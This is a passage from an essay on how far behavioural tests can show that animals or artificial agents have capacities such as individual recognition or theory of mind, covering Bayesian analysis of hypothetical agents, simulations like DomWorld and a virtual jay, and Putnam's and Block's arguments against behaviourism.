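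In T2, the northern neighbour's call comes first from the north and then from the south. An agent passes if it responds more strongly when the call comes from the wrong side. F fails because the call is equally familiar in both places, and C fails because the class is the same. L also fails, but only because the two borders are equally noisy. It would have passed if the wrong border had been a quiet one. P passes because the northern call and the southern border are not a pair on its list, and I passes because the southern border is not in its record for that neighbour.

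T3 uses a loudspeaker to the east, where neither neighbour lives. The experimenter plays the northern neighbour's call until the agent's response weakens, then switches to the southern neighbour's call. An agent passes if its response recovers. L gets used to noise from the east and C gets used to adult males, so neither agent's response recovers. Agents P and I both learn that the northern neighbour is harmless in the east, but not that the southern neighbour is, so both pass.

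F's result is less obvious because F has often heard both neighbours. Suppose its response to a call it has heard *n* times is 100 ÷ (100 + *n*) of the maximum. If it has heard each neighbour 100 times, it responds to both at 50%. After another 300 playbacks of the northern call, it responds to that call at 20% but still responds to the southern call at 50%, so it passes.

In T4, the northern neighbour attacks the resident at a pond outside both territories. Later, each neighbour calls from his own border, and the agent passes if it responds more strongly to the attacker. L fails because the borders are as noisy as before. C fails because both neighbours belong to the same class. P fails because the fight affected only its entry for the pond, so the northern call at the northern border is still on its list. Agent I passes because the attack is in its record for that neighbour.

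F also fails T4. If the attacker called ten times during the fight, F would respond to him at 48% and to the other neighbour at 50%, and an experimenter who accepted a difference in either direction could wrongly count this as a pass. P would have passed if the fight had taken place at the northern border, because it would have removed the northern neighbour's pair from its list.

| Agent | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
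|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| F | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| P | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| I | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If these five agents were the only possibilities and the tests never went wrong, passing each test would be necessary for being agent I, because agent I passes all four. Only passing T4 would be sufficient, because an agent that passed T1, T2 and T3 could still be either P or I.

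### From passes to probabilities

Real tests sometimes give false positives and false negatives, so we assume, using invented figures, that an animal passes a test 90% of the time when the table predicts a pass and 10% of the time when the table predicts a fail.

A hypothetical population of 100,000 birds contains 20,000 that work like each of the five agents. A biologist gives them all T1 and keeps only those that pass. This leaves 90% of the F, P and I birds and 10% of the L and C birds, for a total of 58,000, of which 18,000 (31%) work like agent I. The biologist then gives the remaining birds T2, and so on.

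| Birds that have passed | L | F | C | P | I | Share that work like I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.20 |
| T1 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 0.31 |
| T1 and T2 | 200 | 1,800 | 200 | 16,200 | 16,200 | 0.47 |
| T1, T2 and T3 | 20 | 1,620 | 20 | 14,580 | 14,580 | 0.47 |
| All four | 2 | 162 | 2 | 1,458 | 13,122 | 0.89 |

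Bayes' rule does the same calculation for a single bird whose mechanism is unknown. The biologist starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, which here is 0.2 for each agent. After a pass, the new probability of agent I is:

P(I | pass) = P(I) × P(pass | I) ÷ P(pass)

P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass. The biologist finds it by multiplying each agent's prior by its chance of passing and adding the products. For T1, P(pass) is 0.58, so the new probability is 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or 0.31. The new probabilities then become the priors for T2.

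A shorter way to compare two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. When both agents are expected to pass a test, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds between them. When only agent I is expected to pass, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Multiplied across all four tests, the ratios favour I over L or C by 6,561 to 1 and over F by 81 to 1, but over P by only 9 to 1, so nearly all the remaining doubt concerns P.

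Like repeated failures in one setting, passes that share a cause are weaker evidence than this multiplication implies. For example, if a faulty loudspeaker made the northern neighbour's call sound odd in every test, the true ratios would be smaller.

The result also depends on the assumed pass rates and starting probabilities. If animals passed 70% of the time when the table predicted a pass and 30% when it predicted a fail, four passes would raise the probability of agent I only to 0.60. If a biologist kept the original 90% and 10% but gave agent I a starting probability of only 0.05 and split the rest equally among the other four, four passes would raise the probability of agent I to 0.63.

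The definition of individual recognition matters at least as much. F, P and I can all tell several callers apart, so all three have what Carlson and colleagues call multiple recognition. If that counts as individual recognition, the probability that the bird has the capacity starts at 0.60 and rises to 0.93 after a single pass on T1. A biologist who requires the kind of record agent I has puts the probability at 0.31 after the same pass.

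### Why T3 adds almost nothing

Passing T3 raises the probability that a bird is agent I from 0.468 to 0.473. The same three agents, I, P and F, pass both T1 and T3, so T3 cannot distinguish I from P or F. A pass counts only against L and C, which together made up barely 1% of the remaining birds before T3. A fail would lower the probability of I only to 0.43.

T4 is different because agents P and I are expected to perform differently on it. A bird that passed the first three tests but failed T4 would have an 82% chance of being agent P and a 9% chance of being agent I.

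T3 is a sound experiment. If the biologist ran it first, a pass would raise the probability of I to 0.31, and T1 would add almost nothing afterwards. Whether a test is redundant therefore depends on which experiments came before it. The number of tests that an animal has passed is a poor measure of the evidence, since a pass on T4 alone would raise the probability to 0.69, compared with 0.47 after passes on T1, T2 and T3 together. Two passes on T4 would raise it to 0.95 if their errors were independent.

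Whether a test is redundant also depends on which agents are on the list. An agent that stored only whether it had heard a call before, not how often, would pass T1 and fail T3, because both neighbours' calls are familiar. A biologist who thought an animal might work this way would have a good reason to run both tests.

### An agent that stores the answers

Suppose a sixth agent, M, contains a list of these four tests and the right response to each. After the fight at the pond, M responds strongly to the northern neighbour because that response is on its list. It keeps no record of any caller and has no general rule about attacks.

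M passes every test that agent I passes, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 each time. If all six agents start with equal probabilities, I and M each have a probability of 0.47 after four passes. Repeating the tests would further lower the other agents' probabilities but wouldn't change the odds between I and M.

A new test, T5, could separate I and M. In it, the southern neighbour, rather than the northern one, attacks at the pond. Agent I would then respond more strongly to the southern neighbour. M has no entry for this situation, so it would treat the neighbours alike. A pass on T5 would raise the probability of I from 0.47 to 0.89 and reduce that of M to 0.10. Someone could then propose an agent with five stored answers, and philosophers have imagined a table that covers every possible test.

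The likelihoods alone give no reason to dismiss M, though it may seem too contrived to take seriously. A review of philosopher Elliott Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution* states the law of likelihood: evidence favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first. A version of M that never makes mistakes would be certain to pass all four tests, while agent I would have a 66% chance. By this law, the four passes favour the faultless M over agent I by about 1.5 to 1.

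*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) treats such rivals as a central problem for the law. They are easy to construct, and the law does not require anyone to name them before seeing the results. According to the article, the statistician Richard Royall would reply that anyone troubled by this has evidence that disagrees with their prior beliefs.

The prior in Bayes' rule can express why M is implausible. A wild bird that has never been in an experiment has had no chance to store the answers to four tests. If the biologist gives the original M a prior of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among the other five agents, then after the bird passes all four tests, M has a probability of 0.04 and agent I has a probability of 0.85. A low prior would be harder to justify for an animal that had practised on the same stimuli, as the heifers had with their training photographs.

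Some rival agents that are not contrived also pass all four tests. One might attach its record of attacks to a call instead of a caller. Each caller in this example has only one call, so that agent would behave exactly like agent I. Only a test with neighbours that each have several calls could tell the two agents apart.

### Rivals missing from the list

Adding M to the list made T4 an insufficient test, although neither T4 nor agent I had changed. Whether a behaviour is sufficient evidence for a capacity therefore depends on which alternatives are possible, and an experimenter can include in the calculation only those that someone has thought of. *Critical Notice*, another review of Sober's book, makes the general point that scientists can meaningfully test a theory only against one or more rivals.

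Adding "some other mechanism" would make the list complete, but this hypothesis has no definite chance of passing the tests. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 and the original five agents with 0.16 each. If unknown mechanisms would almost never pass all four tests, four passes would raise agent I's probability to 0.89, as before. If they would pass as often as that agent does, agent I's probability would rise to only 0.42. The review of *Evidence and Evolution* explains that hypotheses of this kind have no objective likelihood because they combine many narrower ones.

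An incomplete list can also make a capable animal look incapable. If a bird failed all four tests, the calculation would give L and C a probability of about 0.50 each. But the list has no agent that keeps the same records as agent I and is too tolerant to act on them. A bird like that would also fail all four tests, and the calculation would wrongly classify it as L or C.

The same problem appeared in a much larger exercise. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues split into two teams to test a method of inferring abilities from results. One team invented 30 agents and generated their scores on tests of object permanence, which dogs once seemed to lack. The other team tried to work out each agent's abilities from the scores, without knowing how the agent had been designed.

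The second team's statistical model included object permanence, memory, vision and several navigation skills. An agent that fails to find a hidden reward may lack any of these. If it does well on tasks that demand memory and navigation but do not hide the reward, poor object permanence becomes a more likely explanation. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. Like the four tests on the resident, it works because different tasks count against different explanations.

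The team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but one specific weakness, such as poor memory. It did worse when an agent's design included something the model left out. One agent had robust object permanence only in tasks with cups, and passed 10% of the others. The model had no variable for task type, so it inferred that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared in all the object-permanence tasks except those with cups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose designs used only features in the model.

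The first team had also included agents it called fraudsters, which mimicked object permanence by using a simpler strategy, such as going to where the reward was last visible. The second team's model failed to detect them because it had no variable for such a strategy and could explain their success only by the abilities it did include. Adding the strategy to the model would help only if, in some tasks, the reward moved after disappearing from view and the agent had enough information to work out where it had gone.

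## Simulations that reproduced animal findings without the capacity

Burden and colleagues invented their agents to test a statistical method. Other researchers have built agents to reproduce particular findings about jays, monkeys and human infants, and some of these agents do so without the capacity that the findings seemed to reveal. The computer scientist Bruce MacLennan introduced the term *synthetic ethology* for studying behaviour by building simple artificial creatures.

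In *Agent-based Models for Animal Cognition*, Van der Vaart and Verbrugge (2008) use an experiment on chimpanzees to argue for studying animal cognition with simulated agents. A subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food, and a barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal. The subordinate generally went for the hidden piece. It may have reasoned about what its rival could see, had an innate preference for eating behind barriers, or learned that food near a barrier is easier to keep. Someone who builds a simulated agent can tell such explanations apart because they know its rules and everything it has learned.

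Such simulations support a short argument:

1. The model agent lacks the capacity.
2. The model agent shows the behaviour that counts as passing the test.
3. Therefore the behaviour is not sufficient evidence of the capacity.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it doesn't imply that the animal also lacks the capacity. Ovenbirds sing with a voice box even though a loudspeaker can produce their song without one. A simulation is a reason to raise the estimate of how often animals without the capacity would pass the test. If that estimate rises from 30% to 60%, and animals with the capacity pass 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds that the animal has the capacity by 1.5 instead of 3. A pass would count against the capacity only if animals without it passed more often than animals with it.

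The strict conclusion is also very easy to reach, since an agent with a stored list of answers would be enough. A biologist wants to know whether an *animal* could pass without the capacity, so the agent has to work in a way that an animal might, and it should match more than the one result its builder had in mind.

### A virtual jay

Western scrub jays bury food to eat later, and other jays steal it if they see where it is. Nathan Emery, Joanna Dally and Nicola Clayton let jays bury worms in ice-cube trays, either in private or while another jay watched from the next cage. Hours later the jays got their trays back in private. They re-buried a larger share of the worms if another jay had watched them bury them, and a larger share if that watcher was dominant rather than subordinate. These results suggested that jays have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others,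 which would let them work out that the watcher knew where their worms were.

Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, built a "virtual bird" that behaves similarly to real corvids but has no record of what other birds see or know. When it buries a worm in front of an onlooker, it may dig the worm up at once and bury it elsewhere. The program sets the chance of this at 0.6 in the first experiment and, in the second, at 0.8 if the onlooker is dominant and 0.4 if it is subordinate.

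The bird stores a memory of each site where it has buried something. Suppose it buries six worms and then moves three of them. It now remembers burying food in nine places, but only six of them contain any. When the tray comes back, the bird tends to search where its memories of burying are strongest, so these extra memories lead it to more empty sites. Each time it finds a worm, it calculates a risk for that tray:

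risk = *U* ÷ (*U* + *S*)

*U* is the total strength of the simulated bird's memories of failed searches in the tray, and *S* is the total for successful ones. If the risk is above 0.6, the bird re-buries the worm. Van der Vaart and colleagues interpret this as stress. Being watched thus makes the bird move more worms. This leaves it with more misleading memories, so it later fails more often and re-buries more. During recovery, the bird does not remember who watched it, or whether anyone did.

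The simulations used the same numbers of birds as the original experiments, seven and nine, and produced statistically significant differences in the same directions. They also matched a pattern that the real experiment was too small to test: the jays seemed to re-bury a larger share of the worms from the tray nearer the onlooker. Van der Vaart and colleagues gave the virtual birds a preference for burying food far from an onlooker, which left fewer worms in the nearer tray. Searches there failed more often, so the birds re-buried a larger share of its worms.

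Some of this agreement arises because the modellers adjusted memory decay, random noise and the stress threshold until the virtual birds performed like real ones. They also fitted the chance of moving a worm to data from the first experiment, and the preference for the far tray to data from the second. The effect of dominance depends on their decision to make dominant onlookers more stressful. But they did not program the most interesting result, that a bird watched while burying food re-buries more of it hours later when alone. That result also held across a range of settings.

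The first premise holds in this case because no part of the program represents another bird's knowledge. Van der Vaart and colleagues rightly conclude only that reasoning about mental states is not necessary to produce these particular results, and they write that jays may still do it.

Other findings about jays require additions to the model. Jays seem to take into account which onlooker saw which cache, and van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that seeing a particular onlooker again reminds a jay of the stress it felt earlier. Only jays that have stolen food appear to re-bury their own, perhaps because only they have learned that a bird in the next cage can ever reach a tray. These suggestions are plausible, but the model was supposed to avoid such additions. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call had complained that accounts without mental states need a new ad hoc rule for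 nearly every result.

### The stress explanation in real jays

The virtual bird led to four predictions about real ones. Jays that re-bury more food later should have moved more of it while being watched. Jays should start re-burying only after several failed searches, and they should re-bury a larger share from emptier trays. Any source of stress should also make them re-bury more, even if no other bird is involved.

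Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last prediction on eight jays. In one session, each jay received a tray but no food to bury. In another, it could bury up to 20 peanuts in a different tray, which the experimenters then emptied while the jay couldn't see. Later the jay got one of these two trays back, along with a new tray and 40 peanuts. A jay that found its peanuts missing should have been stressed and buried more, but the jays buried about the same number whichever tray they got back. They had apparently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller proportion of their peanuts in the robbed tray than in the tray from the session without food.

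A separate experiment with the same jays challenges the model more directly. Each jay buried peanut halves in a single tray during two sessions, one watched and one private, and the experimenters marked the peanuts by session. When the jays could later move the peanuts in private, they took a higher proportion of those they had buried while watched than of the others. The virtual bird calculates one risk for the whole tray, so the model doesn't obviously explain why the jays treated neighbouring peanuts differently.

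Neither result is conclusive. With eight birds, Thom and Clayton could have missed a small effect of theft, and they did not measure stress itself. They tested whether theft made jays bury new food but not whether it made them re-bury old food, although the model attributes both to the same drive. The difference between watched and private peanuts had a p-value of 0.031 on a one-tailed test, equivalent to about 0.06 on a two-tailed test. Thom and Clayton chose the one-tailed test because earlier studies had found the same effect.

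Still, the experiments make stress a much less convincing explanation, but they do not establish that jays have a theory of mind. A jay could pass the single-tray test by remembering which caches it made while another bird was present and following a rule to move those caches later, without any idea of what the other bird knew.

### Primate-like societies from grouping and fighting

Primatologists call some macaque species despotic and others egalitarian. In despotic species, such as rhesus macaques, fights are infrequent but severe, and subordinates rarely fight back. In egalitarian species, such as Tonkean macaques, fights are more frequent, milder and often two-sided. In *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies*, Hemelrijk (1999) asked whether a difference in the intensity of aggression could produce the other differences.

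Her program, DomWorld, developed from models by the biologist Paulien Hogeweg. Eight agents move around a square world whose opposite edges join. An agent that sees no companion within 50 units turns to look for one. If its nearest companion is between 24 and 50 units away, it moves closer. If another agent comes within 2 units, the two may fight.

Each agent has a dominance value, Dom, which other agents can perceive. Agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability:

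P(*i* wins) = Dom*ᵢ* ÷ (Dom*ᵢ* + Dom*ⱼ*)

Before attacking, an agent runs an imaginary fight by the same rule, and attacks only if it wins. After a real fight, the loser flees and the winner chases it briefly. The winner's Dom then rises, and the loser's falls, by:

change = StepDom × (1 − the winner's chance of winning)

StepDom represents the intensity of aggression. Suppose agents with Dom values of 10 and 5 fight, and StepDom is 1. The values become 10.33 and 4.67 if the favourite wins, or 9.33 and 5.67 if the underdog wins. Winning therefore makes further wins more likely, and unexpected wins change the values most.

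Hemelrijk compared "fierce" groups (StepDom values of 0.8 for females and 1.0 for males) with "mild" groups (0.1 and 0.2). Fierce groups developed steeper hierarchies and more one-sided attacks. They also spread out more and fought less often. Their dominant agents tended to be in the centre because habitual losers kept fleeing and ended up at the edge.

Biologists had often explained central positions by W. D. Hamilton's theory of the selfish herd, in which animals seek the centre because it is safest from predators. DomWorld's agents have no preference for the centre. The grouping rules alone do not produce the pattern, since it was much weaker in mild groups with the same rules. In *Towards the integration of social dominance and spatial structure*, Hemelrijk (2000) adds that dominant scalloped hammerhead sharks occupy central positions even though the species does not suffer from predation.

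The match with macaques is broad but incomplete. Hemelrijk lists 13 differences between fierce and mild simulated groups, and compares six of them with differences between despotic and egalitarian macaques. All six agree in direction but not in size. For most of the others, systematic data on macaques were lacking.

### What the agents can perceive

DomWorld's agents do not recognise individuals, so its hierarchies are further evidence that a hierarchy is not sufficient to establish individual recognition. But the agents perceive one another's rank perfectly. Hemelrijk defends this assumption by pointing out that many animals perceive fighting ability from cues such as posture or pheromones. The model would be a poor guide to species that lack reliable cues, whose members might have to remember past opponents.

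Hemelrijk therefore compared these agents, called Perceivers, with Estimators, which recognise each companion and remember how their fights turned out. Estimators developed weaker hierarchies than Perceivers at both intensities of aggression and under all three rules for deciding when to attack. Their other social patterns were also less clear. Each Estimator had its own experiences with each companion, so the group did not converge on one ranking. In this model, individual recognition is unnecessary for a steep hierarchy and makes one less likely.

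Estimators could also form lasting circles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Among Perceivers, circles could appear briefly when ranks changed and some pairs had not yet met again. A biologist who uses a circle as evidence of individual recognition therefore needs to check that it persists through repeated meetings.

Bryson, Ando and Lehmann (2007) argue in *Agent-based modelling as scientific method* that each attribute of an agent should have a plausible counterpart in the animal. This is a general test for assumptions like direct perception of rank. Their example is a hypothetical model of the origin of theory of mind whose agents have perfect access to one another's internal states. The model would not explain how the ability arose, because the programmer would have supplied it.

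### DomWorld and real macaques

Bryson and colleagues rebuilt DomWorld and reproduced Hemelrijk's results. In *Analysis and Replication of Hemelrijk's DomWorld*, Bryson (2008) recalls that several students could not reproduce the reported behaviour from the published papers until Lehmann, then a doctoral student, found what was missing.

Bryson and colleagues compared the model's workings with research on macaques. At the start of a run, males have a Dom of 16 and females a Dom of 8, so a female wins one in three of her fights with males. In despotic macaques, subordinates defeat much higher-ranking animals so rarely that they could find no meaningful statistics on what happens afterwards. Ranks in the model's fierce groups fluctuate constantly, whereas adult macaques seldom change rank. A female macaque's rank usually depends on her mother's rank and her own birth order.

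In 2009 the biologist Han de Vries traced part of this problem to the equations. The chance of winning depends on the ratio of two Dom values, but a fight changes those values by addition. The same fight can therefore have very different effects on high-ranking and low-ranking agents. The table shows what happens when two equal agents fight and StepDom is 1. DomWorld does not let Dom fall below 0.01.

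| Dom of both before | Winner after | Loser after | Winner's chance in a rematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 99% |

A different problem arose with an extension of DomWorld meant to explain why males of many primate species seem to give fertile females better access to food. Some researchers had interpreted this as an exchange for mating. Hemelrijk suggested instead that attracted males approach females more often, which leads to more fights, and females win some of them. Some females then outrank males, who give way to them. In the replication, attraction did increase the number of fights that females started. But a study of Tonkean macaques found no significant change in females' conflicts when they were fertile, and the trend was downward.

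Hemelrijk said from the beginning that DomWorld was not meant to represent any particular species in detail. According to Bryson and colleagues, she regarded such models as aids to intuition, much like thought experiments. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that central positions can arise without a preference for the centre, but it does not support the model's explanation of why macaque societies differ, because its fierce groups develop steep hierarchies through upsets that macaques hardly ever experience.

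In *The Self-organization of Social Complexity in Group-Living Animals*, Hemelrijk, Kappeler and Puga-Gonzalez (2017) report that in later versions of the model, agents that also groom one another show reciprocal support in fights and patterns resembling reconciliation and consolation. These results extend the case that complex social patterns need little cognition, but they do not resolve the objection about stable ranks.

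One of DomWorld's results holds despite that objection. Bryson and colleagues gave 20 agents fixed ranks and reinterpreted the fights as displacements, in which a dominant animal approaches and a subordinate moves away. Dominant agents still ended up in the centre when they moved towards the place the subordinate had left, but not when subordinates fled and nobody followed.

### Networks with one memory node

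The psychologist John Watson used a simulation to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The elementary nature of purposive behavior* (2005), he evolved small neural networks that controlled agents on a 10-by-10 grid with 30 containers, each of which held something beneficial or harmful. An agent could see a container's contents only briefly and from a distance, so it had to remember them as it approached. The most successful 20% of each generation became the parents of the next.

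Watson based one test on Jean Piaget's work on how infants come to understand that hidden objects still exist. At about eight months, in what Piaget called stage IV, infants begin to search under a cover after watching someone hide an attractive object there. To pass, an infant must also leave the cover alone when nothing is under it, because an infant who searches either way might just like the cover. After 4,000 generations, 90% of the agents passed a version of this test. In a further test, 67% behaved as if they approached a container because of its contents. More than half of the successful agents had only one hidden node, which processes information between input and output, and one memory node.

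A sceptic could conclude that the test is too easy, because such a tiny network cannot understand that objects persist. Watson concluded that purposive and intentional behaviour requires very little neural structure. Both accept the same results but disagree about the first premise of the argument, that the agent lacks the capacity. The networks have a simple form of object permanence if the term means using a memory of something hidden to guide action, but passing this test does not show that they have it if the term means representing an object as something that continues to exist wherever it goes.

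Even infants who pass at stage IV have only a limited grasp of hidden objects. After finding a toy several times in one place, they often search there again even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. The early studies of dogs tested whether they could follow an object through unseen movements, an ability that belongs to a later stage in Piaget's scheme. The networks therefore match only an early step in infants' development.

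### Which explanation is simpler?

When two explanations fit the same behaviour, many psychologists appeal to a rule that Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Morgan's canon forbids attributing an action to a higher psychological faculty if a lower one could have produced it. It seems to favour the virtual jay over a jay with a theory of mind, at least for the original experiments. But Morgan did not think simple explanations were more likely to be true, and he later added that the canon allows appeals to a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

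Elliott Sober objects that a default preference for explanations that invoke lower faculties reduces false positives but increases false negatives. He thinks simplicity counts in a hypothesis's favour only when something about the subject gives a reason to expect the simpler hypothesis to be more probable or to predict better.

One such reason concerns adjustable parameters. A model with many of them can fit the accidents of one set of data and then predict the next set badly. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Sober used a criterion devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain this:

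score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

By this criterion, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data at least *e* (about 2.7) times more probable. The virtual jay has three parameters that its builders call adjustable and five fixed settings, some of which they also tuned to data, so it is unclear how many of the eight to count. The theory-of-mind explanation cannot be scored until someone specifies how a mind-reading jay would remember, search and make mistakes.

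The primatologist Frans de Waal has argued that if closely related species behave alike, the same mental process is probably responsible, because separate processes would have had to evolve independently. This argument could favour attributing the higher faculty to chimpanzees, which are closely related to humans. It helps little with scrub jays, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago. If jays have a theory of mind, it very probably evolved separately from the human one.

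These measures can disagree, and a model can look simple because its builder has put the complexity elsewhere. DomWorld's Perceivers need less memory than Estimators, but in their simulated world every animal displays an accurate sign of its fighting ability. Simplicity is also hard to judge because a faculty that psychologists rank as higher may need very little machinery, as Watson's networks suggest.

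Bryson and colleagues accept that scientists should prefer the simpler of two models that make the same predictions, but warn that modellers also have practical reasons to favour simplicity, because complex agents are hard to program, slow to run and difficult to analyse. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposes that researchers drop Morgan's canon, accept whichever explanation the evidence supports, and suspend judgement when it supports neither. For the jays, researchers would build a rival virtual bird that, unlike the first, represents what onlookers know, then run both virtual birds through the single-tray experiment and others that neither was tuned to fit.

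## Whether any behaviour could settle the question, and what looking inside adds

A program with a long enough list of stored answers could match the results of any number of experiments on the two virtual birds. Suppose instead that a biologist knew how an animal would behave in every possible circumstance, including those that never arise. Some philosophers have held that this would settle which capacities the animal has because, in their view, having a capacity is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

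### Logical behaviourism

This doctrine is called logical behaviourism. Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) traces it to a group of philosophers in Vienna in about 1930. Logicians had shown how to translate every statement about numbers into a statement about sets, and the Vienna philosophers hoped to translate statements about minds into statements about actual and possible behaviour in the same way. "Ann is in pain" would mean roughly that Ann winces and groans, or would say that something hurt if anyone asked. If a similar translation worked for recognition, the right dispositions to behave would be both necessary and sufficient for it.

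Nobody completed such a translation. By the 1960s many defenders claimed only that the meaning of a word like "pain" guarantees some link with behaviour, for instance that people in pain normally wince.

Putnam rejects even this weaker claim, and compares pain to polio. Doctors once identified polio by its symptoms, but after they discovered the virus, they said some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam concludes that "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms. Similarly, pain is what normally causes wincing and groaning, and a cause can occur without its usual effects. Biologists could also use "individual recognition" to mean whatever process normally enables animals to tell their companions apart.

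### Pain that never shows

Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain as intensely as anyone else but have trained themselves not to wince, scream or sweat, and who mention their pain only in calm, pleasant voices. A behaviourist could answer that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children share the adults' beliefs and self-control from birth. The super-spartans still report their pain, so Putnam adds "super-super-spartans", who never admit to pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that the pain is unbearable and that screaming would disgrace the family, but will not say so.

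The argument against necessity is:

1. If being in pain just is being disposed to behave in certain ways, nobody can be in pain without that disposition.
2. Super-super-spartans are possible, and they are in pain without any disposition to show it.
3. Therefore being in pain is not just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

A behaviourist can object to the second premise that the story is empty, since no test could distinguish these people from people who feel nothing. Putnam replies that this is true only of behavioural tests. Suppose that scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains and find a simple way to decode them into English. They confirm that the method reveals what ordinary people are thinking, then apply it to the super-super-spartans and read coherent complaints about pain. A spike of electrical activity could have almost any cause, but coherent English would be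 very hard to explain except as a record of thoughts. Putnam accepts that later evidence could overturn this conclusion, for example if a second kind of wave decoded into gloating about how well the first kind had fooled the scientists.

The story is persuasive about pain, which a person can feel without doing anything, but less so about abilities. If a skylark would never treat one neighbour differently from another, whatever its motives or the stakes, it is unclear in what sense the bird would be able to recognise them.

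The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) shows how a behaviourist could use this difference. A disposition consists of conditionals such as "if it hears a stranger, it attacks". The conditionals for a capacity also include an internal state, as in "if it is in state *s* and hears a stranger, it attacks". A skylark at the end of the breeding season may have lost the disposition to treat neighbours and strangers differently but kept the capacity, because it would still treat them differently if it were in its mid-season state. A paralysed person likewise keeps the capacity to answer questions. Defining abilities as capacities therefore avoids Putnam's objection, but it requires the behaviourist to refer to internal states.

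According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), some current theories of belief and desire include dispositions to have further thoughts or conscious experiences as well as dispositions to act. Super-super-spartans have many of these mental dispositions. But if such dispositions count, even a complete record of behaviour would leave some of them out.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Putnam's argument concerns whether behaviour is necessary. Pain behaviour is not sufficient for pain either, because someone can fake it. But Block points out that this argument does not obviously apply to intelligence, since pretending perfectly to be intelligent would seem to require intelligence. Recognition is similar, because an animal would have to tell its neighbours apart to pretend to know them.

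Block therefore needed a different counterexample, and directed it at a version of Alan Turing's test. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block considers a version that leaves them out and defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of messages.

Block's machine stores every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. Their number is finite, so a large team could in principle write them all down, perhaps with the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Each time someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, including its own replies, and prints the next line.

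1. If intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not just the capacity to reply sensibly.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games look brilliant, but the player contributes nothing. Block would accept Martians as intelligent even if their mental processes were quite different from ours. He requires only some minimum richness of processing, but admits that he cannot say what it consists of, so his premise depends on the machine clearly lacking it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*,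 a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

A recognition task avoids arguments about what counts as a sensible reply. Suppose that a resident bird has five neighbours, and that whenever it meets one, he has either kept to his own side or trespassed. The resident thus faces one of ten possible stimuli at each step. It should respond strongly to a neighbour that trespassed at their previous meeting and weakly to any other. Over 100 steps there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories. A table needs a response for every stage of each history, so the number of entries is:

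10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰⁰

A machine with this table would respond correctly whatever the neighbours did, without having a separate record of any of them.

### Too large to build

Nobody could build this table out of ordinary matter, even if each entry took only one bit, for "strong" or "weak". The physicist Seth Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe can register about 10⁹⁰ bits. The table would need about 11 billion times that many. Including gravitation raises Lloyd's figure to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but a table for 120 steps would exceed that too. A bird that remembered only what each neighbour did last time would need five bits of memory, plus the rule for using them.

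Block considers the same objection to the conversation machine, which might have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He answers that logical behaviourists were defining intelligence, and a physically impossible machine can refute a definition as long as its description contains no contradiction. He adds that the obstacle is physical, not psychological. If matter were infinitely divisible, the table of conversations might fit inside a head without any change in human psychology.

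This is a good objection to a definition, but a biologist weighing evidence can ignore mechanisms that could not exist. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) tries to reconcile Block's argument with the common feeling that a machine that really passed Turing's test would deserve credit. In a shorter summary, Shieber (2006) argues that passing is sufficient if people accept statistical rather than logical proof and make weak assumptions about what could physically exist.

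The recognition task shows how such a proof could work. A machine that used all the matter in the universe to store the first 89 steps of a 100-step test would have to guess the last 11. If the experimenter picked the stimuli at random, the machine would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting those steps right. Ten more steps would reduce the chance to about one in two million. A long, unpredictable test can therefore practically rule out a lookup table as an explanation, but a short one cannot, because a table for five steps has only 111,110 entries.

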